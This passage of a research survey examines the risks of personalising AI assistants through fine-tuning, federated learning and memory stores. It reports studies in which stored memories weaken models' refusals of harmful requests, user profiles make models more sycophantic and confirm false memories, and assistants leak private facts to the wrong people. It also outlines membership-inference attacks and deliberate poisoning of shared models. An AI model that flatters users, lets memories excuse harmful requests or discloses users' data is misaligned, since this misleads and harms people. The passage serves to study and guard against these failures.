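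| Qwen 8B, science | 6.8% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 77.7% | 75.9% |

Harmless fine-tuning made some models less safe and others safer, and SafeLoRA sometimes made models less safe while also lowering their accuracy. Some of the measurements are unreliable. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered unsafe questions the same way, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as harmful. The results also depended on which questions were used. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B looked safer on one set and less safe on another.

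Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened in the first two passes over the data and then recovered. This could be a problem for personal models, because a phone may stop training after a pass or two. But the experiments used thousands of examples of school-style tasks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of adapters trained on one person's messages.

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes another remedy, developed with personalised models in mind. It adds a fixed safety module to the adapter, and the paper reports that this outperforms other adapter methods.

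Oh and Bui argue that many small losses of safety could add up to a large one in federated training, because each round starts from the last averaged model. They add that the operator may miss these losses because it can't see users' conversations. They don't measure this accumulation, and averaging could equally cancel out changes that differ between users.

### When harmless memories weaken refusals

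An assistant can become less safe without any training. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 by giving them harmless memories of users' everyday lives and then making harmful requests. They compared assistants using one of five memory systems with the same assistants without memories.

| Model | Harmful answers without memories | With memories, lowest and highest of five systems |
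| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The memories seem to supply an innocent explanation for harmful requests. In one example, an assistant that knew its user went hiking treated a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. Measurements of Qwen3-8B support this, because memories moved its internal representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones. Ana's years as a nurse might similarly make a request about lethal doses look professional. This is hard to fix because sometimes the request would be professional.

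Guo and colleagues' remedy has the assistant look for memories that might excuse a request and then remind itself not to use them that way. They tested it on GPT-4o mini with three memory systems. With MemOS, harmful answers fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the level without memories, and a score for answering questions about the user's past rose slightly, from 44.2 to 44.9. With A-Mem, harmful answers fell less, from 29.7% to 24.1%, and the score dropped from 30.0 to 24.4. The remedy's effect on this score therefore depends heavily on how a system stores its memories.

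### Agreement-seeking after personalisation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it shouldn't. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers haven't clearly separated it from personalisation. Giving Ana the short replies she prefers is personalisation, while agreeing with her when she gives a wrong dose, because she used to be a nurse, is sycophancy. Other cases are harder to classify, such as explaining a tax policy in terms that match her politics.

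The most realistic evidence comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 requests each. They then gave five models either these conversations or a short profile drawn from them, and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts. Members of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

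| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the user's history. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so not all of its increase in sycophancy came from personalisation.

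A larger and newer test found a smaller effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for made-up users, counting only agreement that the facts or context didn't justify. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised unjustified agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using someone else's profile instead made little difference.

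Long histories had less effect than short profiles. Long conversations with a made-up user raised unjustified agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversations were with a different user from the one asking. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase was only 2.4 to 3.5 points. So in both studies, most models that became more sycophantic did so mainly in response to a short summary of the user. Neither study followed a model whose parameters kept changing to please one person.

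Training on approval could add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model for 1,000 steps with an automatic judge that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness. The model agreed without justification 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite qualities, and the gap was still growing when training ended. They chose qualities likely to show the effect, so the result is evidence that the effect can happen, but doesn't estimate its usual size.

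*OP-Bench* (2026) identifies a form of sycophancy specific to assistants with memory, in which the assistant confirms a memory it doesn't have. If Ana wrongly says she told it about an allergy, it might agree instead of pointing out that it has no record of this. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that personalisation can also distort factual answers. Its remedy detects when personal information interferes with facts inside the model and restores the factual part, though the tests covered only a few open models.

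Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy of withholding the profile when a question calls for a factual correction. They didn't test how much less useful this would make the assistant. An assistant that ignored Ana's profile on medical questions would be less likely to defer to her as a former nurse, but it would also ignore her allergy.

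## Why failures on individual devices are hard to see

If Ana's personal model starts making mistakes in Portuguese, the company that built it may never find out. An engineer would normally read some of the messages the model got wrong, but those are on Ana's phone. Secure aggregation hides her update, and the noise that protects her privacy can also hide changes that affect only a few people.

Gascón and Raykova list questions that developers can't answer just from knowing that a model is running on people's phones: whether a translation model is struggling with new slang in one region, whether an image classifier does worse in the lighting common in some places, and whether users are ignoring suggested replies that are correct but socially awkward.

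### How averages hide harm

Suppose an update lowers accuracy by 30 points for 1% of users and affects nobody else. Average accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. If the other 99% each gain half a point, the average rises by about 0.2 points, and the update looks like an improvement.

A test on millions of phones can detect a 0.3-point fall in the average, but the average doesn't show whether every user lost 0.3 points or 1% of users lost 30. Averages can also hide misplaced confidence. If a model is 80% confident in its answers to two equally large groups, but is right 60% of the time for one and 100% for the other, its confidence still matches its overall accuracy.

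Operators can avoid much of this by reporting how results vary between users. *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) proposes reporting the percentage of users whose personal model beats both the shared model and one trained on their data alone. It also proposes separate measures of lost accuracy, because figures for the users who gained don't measure how much the others lost.

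Privacy noise needn't prevent this kind of reporting. Suppose 10,000 phones each report only whether accuracy fell by more than 10 points, and 100 report that it did. With ε = 1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the count, so the operator would still see a number close to 100. The operator would not learn who the 100 users were or what had gone wrong.

### Six silent failures

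Oh and Bui use the term "silent failures" for harmful changes in a model's behaviour that are hard to detect because federated learning limits what the operator can see. They describe six, all for large models that clients personalise by training adapters:

| Failure | Proposed mechanism | Why the operator may miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amplified bias | Clients train on skewed data, and averaging their adapters widens the gap between demographic groups | It can't see users' demographics or labels |
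| Confidence miscalibration | Training on inaccurate or changed local data reinforces confident wrong answers | Averaging smooths out local errors, and it lacks test data from the client's field |
| Fairness collapse | Adapters fit different styles of prompt, and their average serves some clients much worse than others | It can't see each client's results |
| Adaptation misalignment | Fitting a narrow local task damages general skills or safety training | It can't tell useful learning from forgetting |
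| Out-of-domain degradation | A model specialised for one client does badly on unfamiliar material | It can't test one client's model on another's data |
| Alignment erosion | Small losses of safety or reliability build up over many rounds | It can't read the replies, and each loss is small |

Unlike amplified bias, which concerns demographic groups, fairness collapse concerns clients. If accuracy is 80% at each of four hospitals and an update changes this to 90%, 90%, 90% and 50%, the average is still 80%. Oh and Bui would measure the standard deviation between clients, which rises from 0 to about 17 points. They also suggest that some failures lead to others, such as amplified bias making fairness collapse more likely, but present these links as conceptual.

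They then rated twelve benchmarks by whether each measures these failures directly, partly or not at all. The six federated benchmarks mostly measure system performance, such as how well training copes with uneven data or unreliable phones. None covers confidence miscalibration, even partly. The six centralised benchmarks mostly measure behaviour. Four of them, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, directly test for the kind of safety loss that occurs in alignment erosion, but they require access to the model and its replies. But FedLLM-Bench, a federated benchmark for language models, directly measures adaptation misalignment, which none of the centralised benchmarks covers.

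The paper is an argument and a survey of benchmarks. Oh and Bui did not measure how often silent failures occur, and they acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement. Their rating of PFLlib, a library for testing personalised federated learning, looks harsh. They rate it as not covering out-of-domain degradation at all, although they say it supports tests of how well models generalise across clients.

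Oh and Bui conclude that benchmarks are missing because federated learning itself prevents the access that behavioural tests need. Their survey is weak evidence for this, since it may be that nobody has built the benchmarks. Operators also usually have access to the shared model, though not to users' data, so they can run HarmBench on each new version and notice if it has started answering dangerous requests.

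Personal models are harder to test, but a phone could test its own model with a fixed set of questions and report only the number of failures. This would reveal whether the model had stopped refusing requests it used to refuse, without using any of the user's messages. The Google and Apple studies of on-device testing measured accuracy and product use instead.

### Testing on the device

In Wang and colleagues' study of Gboard personalisation, each phone reported how the model's accuracy changed for its user, so the results showed losses that an average would hide. The researchers also grouped the results by how well the shared model had served each user, and found that the worst-served users gained most. They state no privacy budget for the accuracy figures that phones sent.

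A phone can run this test only if it has the right answer to compare with the model's output. A keyboard gets the answer when the user types the next word, but a speech recogniser has no correct transcript of what the user said. Users' corrections are a poor substitute because they cover only the mistakes that users notice and fix.

Paulik and colleagues therefore used a separate model to estimate how likely each recognised word was to be correct. It estimated the error rate at 14.4% from 10,000 requests, 13.2% from 100,000 and 13.1% from 300,000. They found that estimates settled only at about 100,000 requests, so speakers of a rare dialect might never make enough requests for a reliable estimate of their own error rate. If the separate model also overestimated how likely words spoken in their accent were to be correctly recognised, the estimated error rate would be too low however many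 requests they made.

Apple could check how personalisation affected accuracy by having people transcribe a sample of recordings that had reached its servers. An assistant that runs entirely on the phone wouldn't provide such a sample.

Some users never appear in the results because Apple's system runs tests only on phones whose owners have opted in and that meet the usual conditions for federated training. If people with old phones or no home Wi-Fi have more problems, the tests will understate how common those problems are. Paulik and colleagues describe removing identifiers from the results but mention adding noise only to model updates, so the tests have no stated privacy budget. Apple does use differential privacy in its opt-in device analytics.

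### Comparing groups of users

In a live comparison, some users get a new model while others keep the old one, and the operator compares what they do. This can reveal problems that tests on stored data miss. Paulik and colleagues tuned Apple's news recommendations twice, reducing prediction error on phones by 86% in one run and 23% in the other. In live comparisons, daily article views rose by almost the same amount, 1.98% and 1.87%. The two error figures aren't directly comparable because the runs defined a successful prediction differently, but the results still show that a large improvement in a test can mean little to users.

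A live comparison doesn't show how many people a new model harms, because each user gets only one of the models and the operator can't tell how they would have fared with the other. On-device testing is better here because it runs both models on the same text.

The operator can compare subgroups, such as speakers of one language, if it knows which ones to look at. Apple's app-selection trial ran on about 15 million devices, so a subgroup of 1% would have had about 75,000 devices in each half of an even split. That would be enough to detect quite small effects, but Ji and colleagues report only overall results, including a 0.07% rise in the rate of completed tasks. Google's live test of Gboard models also compared averages.

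Comparing training methods is harder because the usual statistics assume that the two groups of phones being compared are independent. Daly and colleagues point out that phones in a federated round depend on one another, because the server waits for enough of them before it proceeds. A change to one group can therefore affect the other.

### Debugging with synthetic data

Once a count has revealed a problem, engineers want examples. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) proposed training a model with differential privacy to produce made-up examples that resemble users' data. Engineers can read these instead of the users' data.

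In a test on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, Augenstein and colleagues introduced a bug that joined the first two words of 10% of sentences, so that "Good day" became a single unknown word. An operator would notice more unknown words but not know why. The researchers trained a model to generate the unknown words letter by letter. Seven of its ten most likely "words" contained a space, such as "i have", which made the cause obvious. The privacy guarantee was weak (ε = 9.22).

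In another test, a bug swapped light and dark in images of handwriting on half the phones. Augenstein and colleagues trained one image generator on users whose handwriting the app recognised well and another on users it recognised badly. Comparing the two sets of made-up images revealed the bug. The simulation had only 3,400 users and an ε of about 10 million, so it gave no meaningful privacy. Augenstein and colleagues calculated what the budgets would be for an app with 2 million users, training for 1,000 rounds with 1,000 users in each:

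| Users in the selected group | Average rounds per user | ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,250,000 | 0.8 | 1.48 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 1.79 |
| 250,000 | 4 | 2.38 |

A smaller group gets weaker privacy because each member has to take part more often. If a bug affected only 1% of users, or 20,000 people, each would take part about 50 times on average, and ε would be much higher. The operator could use fewer rounds or more noise, but the examples would be less likely to show the bug. Augenstein and colleagues list bugs in a small amount of data as an unsolved problem.

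### Running published programs on uploaded data

Google's system for its Recorder app comes closer to letting engineers read the data. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how phones upload encrypted transcripts from users who have agreed to this. A language model inside an enclave sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals. A model in the enclave can also grade summaries written by the phone's own model, which could reveal faults the phone can't detect. Finding faults that affect small groups would still depend on the grader, which might misjudge summaries in a dialect it handles badly.

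Engineers can change the question without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the program adds noise to the totals whatever the model is asked. But they can't keep querying the same data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the access policy limits how often each upload may be used, and in its example the limit is once. Under that limit, an engineer who learned that 3% of summaries were bad would need new uploads to find out why.

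Lagzdin and Ramage give a user-level budget of ε = 1 for their example. But Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload separately, so this budget applies to a whole user only if each phone uploads once in the period the budget covers.

Small groups can also disappear from the results. If engineers list the categories in advance, the program can report even small counts with noise. If it has to discover the categories, it leaves out any whose noisy count is below a threshold, because a very rare category could expose one person. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, give the threshold as

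1 + σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability δ. With a budget of ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 6 uploads. If engineers divide that budget among ten features of the data, each with two levels of detail, it rises to about 25. Among 10,000 uploads, a problem in 1% of them would pass either threshold, but a problem in 0.1% would usually pass only the lower one.

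Chen and colleagues have a language model suggest categories that the search may have missed. This helps with rare problems that someone could guess, but not with problems nobody would think of.

These tools weaken the claim that the gap is structural. An operator can count a failure if a phone or an enclave program can recognise it and it affects enough people. The operator is much worse at finding failures nobody thought to test for, because finding those usually starts with looking at individual cases.

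### Deliberate corruption

Hidden updates also make it harder to find a client that corrupts the shared model on purpose. An operator that could see each update might notice one unlike the rest, but with secure aggregation it sees only the sum. Daly and colleagues add that verifying what a client computed can be difficult. Clipping limits how far any one client can move the model, and Apple's system accepts only genuine devices, but many genuine devices could still act together. False data can also distort the statistics that operators use to look for failures. Cheu and colleagues warn that invented uploads can make a group look larger than it is, which would defeat a rule that releases results only for groups above a certain size. Differential privacy would still protect the real users, but it wouldn't correct the totals.

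## What a personal model or memory retains about its user

If Ana's phone trains her personal model and keeps it on the device, it sends no updates, so nobody can reconstruct her messages from them. But the model and her assistant's memory store still hold information about her. Other people can get this information by examining the model's parameters or the saved text, or by reading the system's outputs, which include replies, typing suggestions and anything the assistant sends on her behalf.

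| | Stored parameters or text | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone with the unlocked phone or a copy of the files | Yes | Yes, by running the model |
| Another user of Ana's account | Saved text, if the app displays it | Yes |
| A website or tool that the assistant deals with | No | Only what the assistant sends it |
| The operator | If they are on its servers | If it runs the model or keeps the replies |

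Anyone who opens a memory store can read it. An adapter is a list of numbers, but a thief could load it onto the same base model, which is often public, and compute the probability the adapted model assigns to any sentence. Someone who borrows Ana's tablet couldn't do that, but might type "my new address is" and see the keyboard finish the sentence.

### How much an adapter can hold

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity by training adapters to memorise random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so an adapter can predict one better than chance only by storing part of it. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a list of 2,048, which makes 704 bits of information. If the trained model gives a sequence the probability p, the adapter has stored

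704 + log₂ p

bits of it, or none if the result is negative. For example, a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ means 604 stored bits.

On a very small language model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full retraining. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored about 50% more than adapters of the same size on the attention layers. On two larger models, adapters of rank 1 stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped.

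A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, although Tan and colleagues tested no model above 1.5 billion parameters. A random eight-digit number takes 26.4 bits to store. The table shows how many such numbers would fit in this adapter, and in the private adapter and the eight-number code that Sui and colleagues compared.

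| Personal component | Capacity | Eight-digit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank-16 adapter, 40 million parameters | 80 million bits | About 3 million |
| Private adapter, 4.19 million parameters | 8.4 million bits | About 320,000 |
| Eight-number code, 16 bytes | 128 bits | 4 |

The 16-byte code can't hold more than 128 bits, but that system also needs the user's history or a summary of it, which can hold far more.

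Ordinary text would fit easily too. Suppose storing each word Ana writes takes 10 bits beyond what the base model could already predict. The rank-16 adapter would then have room for 8 million words, or 11 years of writing at 2,000 words a day. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to protect her, and what the adapter retains depends on how the phone trains it.

### Which secrets training leaves in an adapter

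Tan and colleagues also planted secrets about fictitious users in the training data for a more ordinary task, answering questions about personnel records. The secrets were random codes, such as "49" for the question "What is the code of user80400?". They trained a rank-4 adapter on a small language model for three passes over 2,000 examples. In ordinary supervised training, where the model learns to predict the given answer, the adapter stored most of the secrets that appeared several times. The last column shows the probability of giving the right answer, calculated from the average number of stored bits.

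| Secret | Appearances in the data | Bits stored | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two digits (6.6 bits) | 4 | 5.4 | 1 in 2.3 |
| Eight digits (26.4 bits) | 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| Eight digits | 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| Eight digits | 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

A phone number that Ana typed once would be hard to extract from such an adapter, but one she typed 16 times would not be.

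The training objective made a large difference to what the adapter stored. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns only from whether they were right. This adapter stored none of the secrets. The model never wrote any of the eight-digit numbers, so it never received a reward for one. It wrote some of the two-digit codes by chance, but too rarely to learn them.

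An assistant that learns from Ana's ratings of its replies should therefore store fewer of her secrets than one that learns to predict her messages, but it could still store some. On an arithmetic task, where the model often found the right answer by itself, it stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples when trained with GRPO, compared with about 193 under supervised training. An assistant could learn Ana's address if it often repeats it in replies that she rates highly.

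Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied what makes models memorise private details, using student essays, made-up job applications and medical case reports. In one test, they gave the model only a patient's identifier and asked for the diagnosis, which it could get right only from memory. Memorisation was worse with small datasets and large training steps, and it kept rising long after the model had stopped improving on new text. Stopping training at that point removed much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare details that the model couldn't predict from anything else. One person's messages are a small dataset, and phone numbers and passwords are details of this kind.

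Their remedy starts by splitting the data into two halves and training a reference model on one of them. While the main model trains on the other half, each token adds a penalty of

w × max(0, log p − log p_ref − ε)

where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the two models give the correct token, ε is a tolerance and w sets the strength. The penalty applies only when the main model is much more confident than a model that never saw that half of the data. If ε is 0.1 and every token stays within the tolerance, an eight-token secret can be at most e^0.8, or 2.2, times as likely as under the reference model. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, this brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of accuracy, while differential privacy gave up most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

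The method might suit personal models, where strong differential privacy would prevent personalisation. A password that Ana typed once would be in only one half of her messages, so it would incur the penalty. Her sister's name would be in both halves, so the model could learn it. But the model could also learn a secret that Ana typed often, because it would be in both halves too. Another limitation is that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used records about many people, not one person's messages.

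### Testing for a particular message

An attacker would already know that Ana's adapter was trained on her data, so they would use membership inference to find out whether she had written a particular text, such as an email to a divorce lawyer.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that estimates whether a text was used to fine-tune a model. The attacker compares the log-probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its base model assign to the text's words, using only the words that the fine-tuned model does not rank first. Fine-tuning on a text usually raises the log-probabilities of these words too. The attacker divides the total increase by the total decrease, so changes of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 give a score of 3. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

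Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 news passages, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The table shows the share of training passages that the attack detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of other passages.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

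Guessing would detect 1%, so LoRA protected the smallest model almost completely. The protection was weaker for the larger models and also depended on the text. On another news dataset, the attack detected 46.7% of the passages used to train Llama 2 with LoRA.

Even a 17.6% detection rate may be of little use to an attacker who has only vague suspicions. If someone tests 1,000 possible messages, ten of which Ana wrote, the attack would find about two of those ten and wrongly flag about ten others. The attack is more useful to someone with good reason to suspect one particular message.

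These rates may not hold for personal adapters. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, and one person's smaller dataset would probably lead to more memorisation. But most of their false alarms came from short texts, and most phone messages are short.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, which compares the two models over many short stretches of text instead of averaging over the whole. Across eleven datasets, it raised the average detection rate from 5.2% for the best earlier method to 14.6%, again with 1% false alarms. Because attacks are still improving this quickly, a low detection rate against LoRA is weak evidence that an adapter retains little. Both attacks need the probability of each token. Someone with the adapter file can compute these probabilities, and some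 server software returns them, but someone who can only chat with Ana's assistant usually can't get them.

LoRA also reduces memorisation in federated training. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, found that it did so by up to a factor of ten, without much loss of performance, in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. This matters because every client receives the shared model, and a curious client could try to recover other people's text by prompting it. The result is compatible with the capacity measurements. LoRA trains far fewer parameters and stores less in each, but it still has ample room for a secret that appears often.

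### What assistants disclose from memory

The main danger with a memory store is that the assistant will mention a true and properly stored fact to the wrong person or in the wrong setting.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save facts as text and usually add them to the prompt of every new conversation. The researchers gave 18 models between 4 and 16 memories at a time and asked questions for which some of the memories were irrelevant. For the median model, irrelevant memories inappropriately influenced the reply in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this is not an everyday rate. The replies went to the user, so they would reveal a secret only if someone else was using the account or reading the screen.

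The CIMemories test covers messages to other people. It gives a model a user's profile and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026). For each task, labels mark which facts would be inappropriate to share, such as medical history in a loan application. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that after 48 tasks, a small model had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the facts at least once. Training the model to judge what suits each setting kept that share below 5%.

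Even a small chance of disclosure adds up over many tasks. If every fact had the same independent chance of being disclosed in each task, a chance of about 0.6% per task would give each fact a 26% chance of being disclosed at least once in 48 tasks. An assistant that sends several messages a day for Ana would pass 48 tasks within weeks.

*Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, like making it more helpful, can increase the chance that it adds stored details where they don't belong, such as a family inheritance dispute in a visa application. An assistant with both a personal adapter and a memory store could therefore leak more from the store because of how its adapter was trained.

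Explicit instructions only partly stop models from revealing too much about a user. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tested eleven models that had been told how precisely they could describe a person. A user might, for example, let an assistant mention Germany but not Berlin. The models broke the limit more often when it required them to be vague and when the task was closely related to the protected fact. The limit and the task mattered more than which model was used, so choosing a better model may not solve the problem.

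The risk is greater when several people share an assistant. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) uses 265 workplace scenarios. For example, a colleague might be allowed to know that an employee is busy at ten, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Giving the agents a memory made them better at leaving out facts that didn't belong in a task, but it also let more information reach the wrong user, including facts that entered that user's agent or memory even if the user never saw them. Human checkers agreed with only about 81% of the labels for who was allowed to know what, so some of the violations are debatable.

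None of the PiSAs scenarios involved an attacker, so a website that deliberately tried to extract Ana's memories might get more. The safest design is to keep a fact out of the prompt when the task doesn't need it, because the model then can't disclose it. But Gupta and colleagues found that dividing up the data also made their systems less useful.

### Deleting a user's data

Ana can delete one entry from a memory store and keep the rest. If the assistant still has the conversation the entry came from, it could save the same fact again, so a thorough deletion has to include the conversation.

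An adapter has no separate entry for each fact. To remove a fact, the phone has to delete the adapter and train a new one without the messages that contain that fact. Removing everything is easier, since the phone only has to delete the adapter file and any backups.

Removing one person from a shared model is much harder, because that person's data has slightly changed parameters that everyone uses. Retraining the model without the data is certain to work, but in federated training this means asking thousands of other phones to take part again. The operator can't subtract the person's update, because secure aggregation hid it and every later round started from a model that included it. An operator can prepare for deletions by training separate sub-models on separate groups of users. With 20 groups, it would have to retrain only one sub-model, but each would learn from only a twentieth of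 the data. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it appears not to have been trained on someone's data, but they can't guarantee that nothing remains. Training with differential privacy reduces the problem in advance.

#### A deletable component for each user

Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, propose keeping users' data out of the shared parameters from the start. Their system, developed at Microsoft AI, has a frozen base model and four shared adapters for areas such as programming and security. Each user also has a folder of 2 to 5 MB with three components:

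- a short list of numbers that favours some of the shared adapters over others
- sets of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal calculations to change its style
- a rank-4 LoRA adapter trained on the user's preferences

Deleting the folder removes the user's influence without retraining. To check this, the system generates answers without loading the folder and compares their word frequencies with those of the unpersonalised model. It passed 82% of these checks with one base model and 89% with the other.

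With the folder unloaded, the system runs the same parameters as the unpersonalised model, so the 11% to 18% of cases that failed the check reflect randomness in the answers, not failed deletion. The pass rates depend mostly on how much randomness the check allows. They would have been 24% and 17% with half the tolerance, and 97% and 99% with one and a half times the tolerance. The assurance that deletion works comes from the system's design, and it holds only while the shared adapters never learn from users' data. If the operator started improving them with users' conversations, deleting a user's folder would no longer remove everything learned from that user.

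Schneider and colleagues tested only four made-up users, each interested in a different area. They also point out that if everything about a user is kept in one folder, a thief needs only that folder and can run it at home if the base model is public. They recommend encrypting the folders and limiting access to them.

### When European regulators treat a model as personal data

EU data protection law applies to information about an identifiable person and often lets that person demand its erasure. Whether the law covers a trained model depends on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained how to decide this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so regulators must judge each case. For a model to count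 as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it and the chance of getting such data through queries, even by accident, must both be "insignificant". Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

The EDPB says a model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about the people whose data trained it. One of its examples is a model fine-tuned to mimic a person's voice. By the same reasoning, an adapter trained to write like Ana and remember her sister's name would be personal data, even though it is only a list of numbers. The membership inference results would matter for a shared model, since the EDPB mentions such attacks as a way to obtain information. But it sets no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether a detection rate of 17.6% would count as insignificant.

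The *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), published jointly by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency, advises against assuming that either the updates or the finished model are anonymous. Whether updates are anonymous depends on whether someone could extract information about a person whose data was used in training, and the organisation responsible should determine this when it designs the system. Training on the device doesn't exempt a provider from data protection law, because the local model may memorise personal data. The UK guidance in RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) likewise warns that federated learning doesn't stop a model's output from revealing personal information, and suggests adding differential privacy.

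The joint report also says that reconstructing training data from updates may be impossible in most cases. That claim fits the results for images better than those for text. An operator that receives separate, unprotected updates from a language model trained on one person's messages would find it hard to argue that the updates are anonymous. It could argue this more easily if it saw only a noisy sum of updates from thousands of phones.

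## Which failures carry over to AI assistants that learn from private data

Each failure of federated learning occurs only under certain conditions. Whether an AI assistant meets those conditions depends on what changes when it adapts to a user and where that change happens.

### Five designs

| Design | What changes | Where companies use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory store | Saved text that the assistant reads at each request | ChatGPT and Muse |
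| Personal adapter on the device | Parameters for one user, trained on the phone | Apple's self-training keyboard is the closest example |
| Personal adapter on a server | Parameters for one user, kept in a data centre | Mainly research systems |
| Central training on conversations | Parameters of one model for everybody | ChatGPT and most other major chatbots |
| Federated training | Parameters of one model for everybody | Gboard and Apple's app selection |

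A product can combine several of these. ChatGPT, for example, has a memory store, and OpenAI also trains its models on users' conversations.

### ChatGPT and Dots

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of short notes, with room for a couple of thousand tokens according to Fortune (2024). ChatGPT wrote these notes during conversations, usually after a clear cue such as a request to remember a trip, and they tended to go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a later background process that composes memories from past conversations. OpenAI introduced the first version in April 2025 and a much more capable one in June 2026. *Dreaming* describes how the memories change but doesn't disclose whether any parameters change for individual users.

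ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of these memories. They can also see, edit or delete the information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. But the summary leaves things out, and OpenAI admits that users can't see everything, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*.

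OpenAI also trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots use consumers' conversations for training by default. When ChatGPT's memory feature was new, OpenAI treated saved memories as ordinary conversation data, Fortune reported, so a private note could become training data for the model everybody uses.

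Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, are agents that keep working between conversations. Each has its own cloud computer and works across the apps its user connects. A new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how the user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that dots run on the GPT-6 Astra model and learn continuously from feedback.

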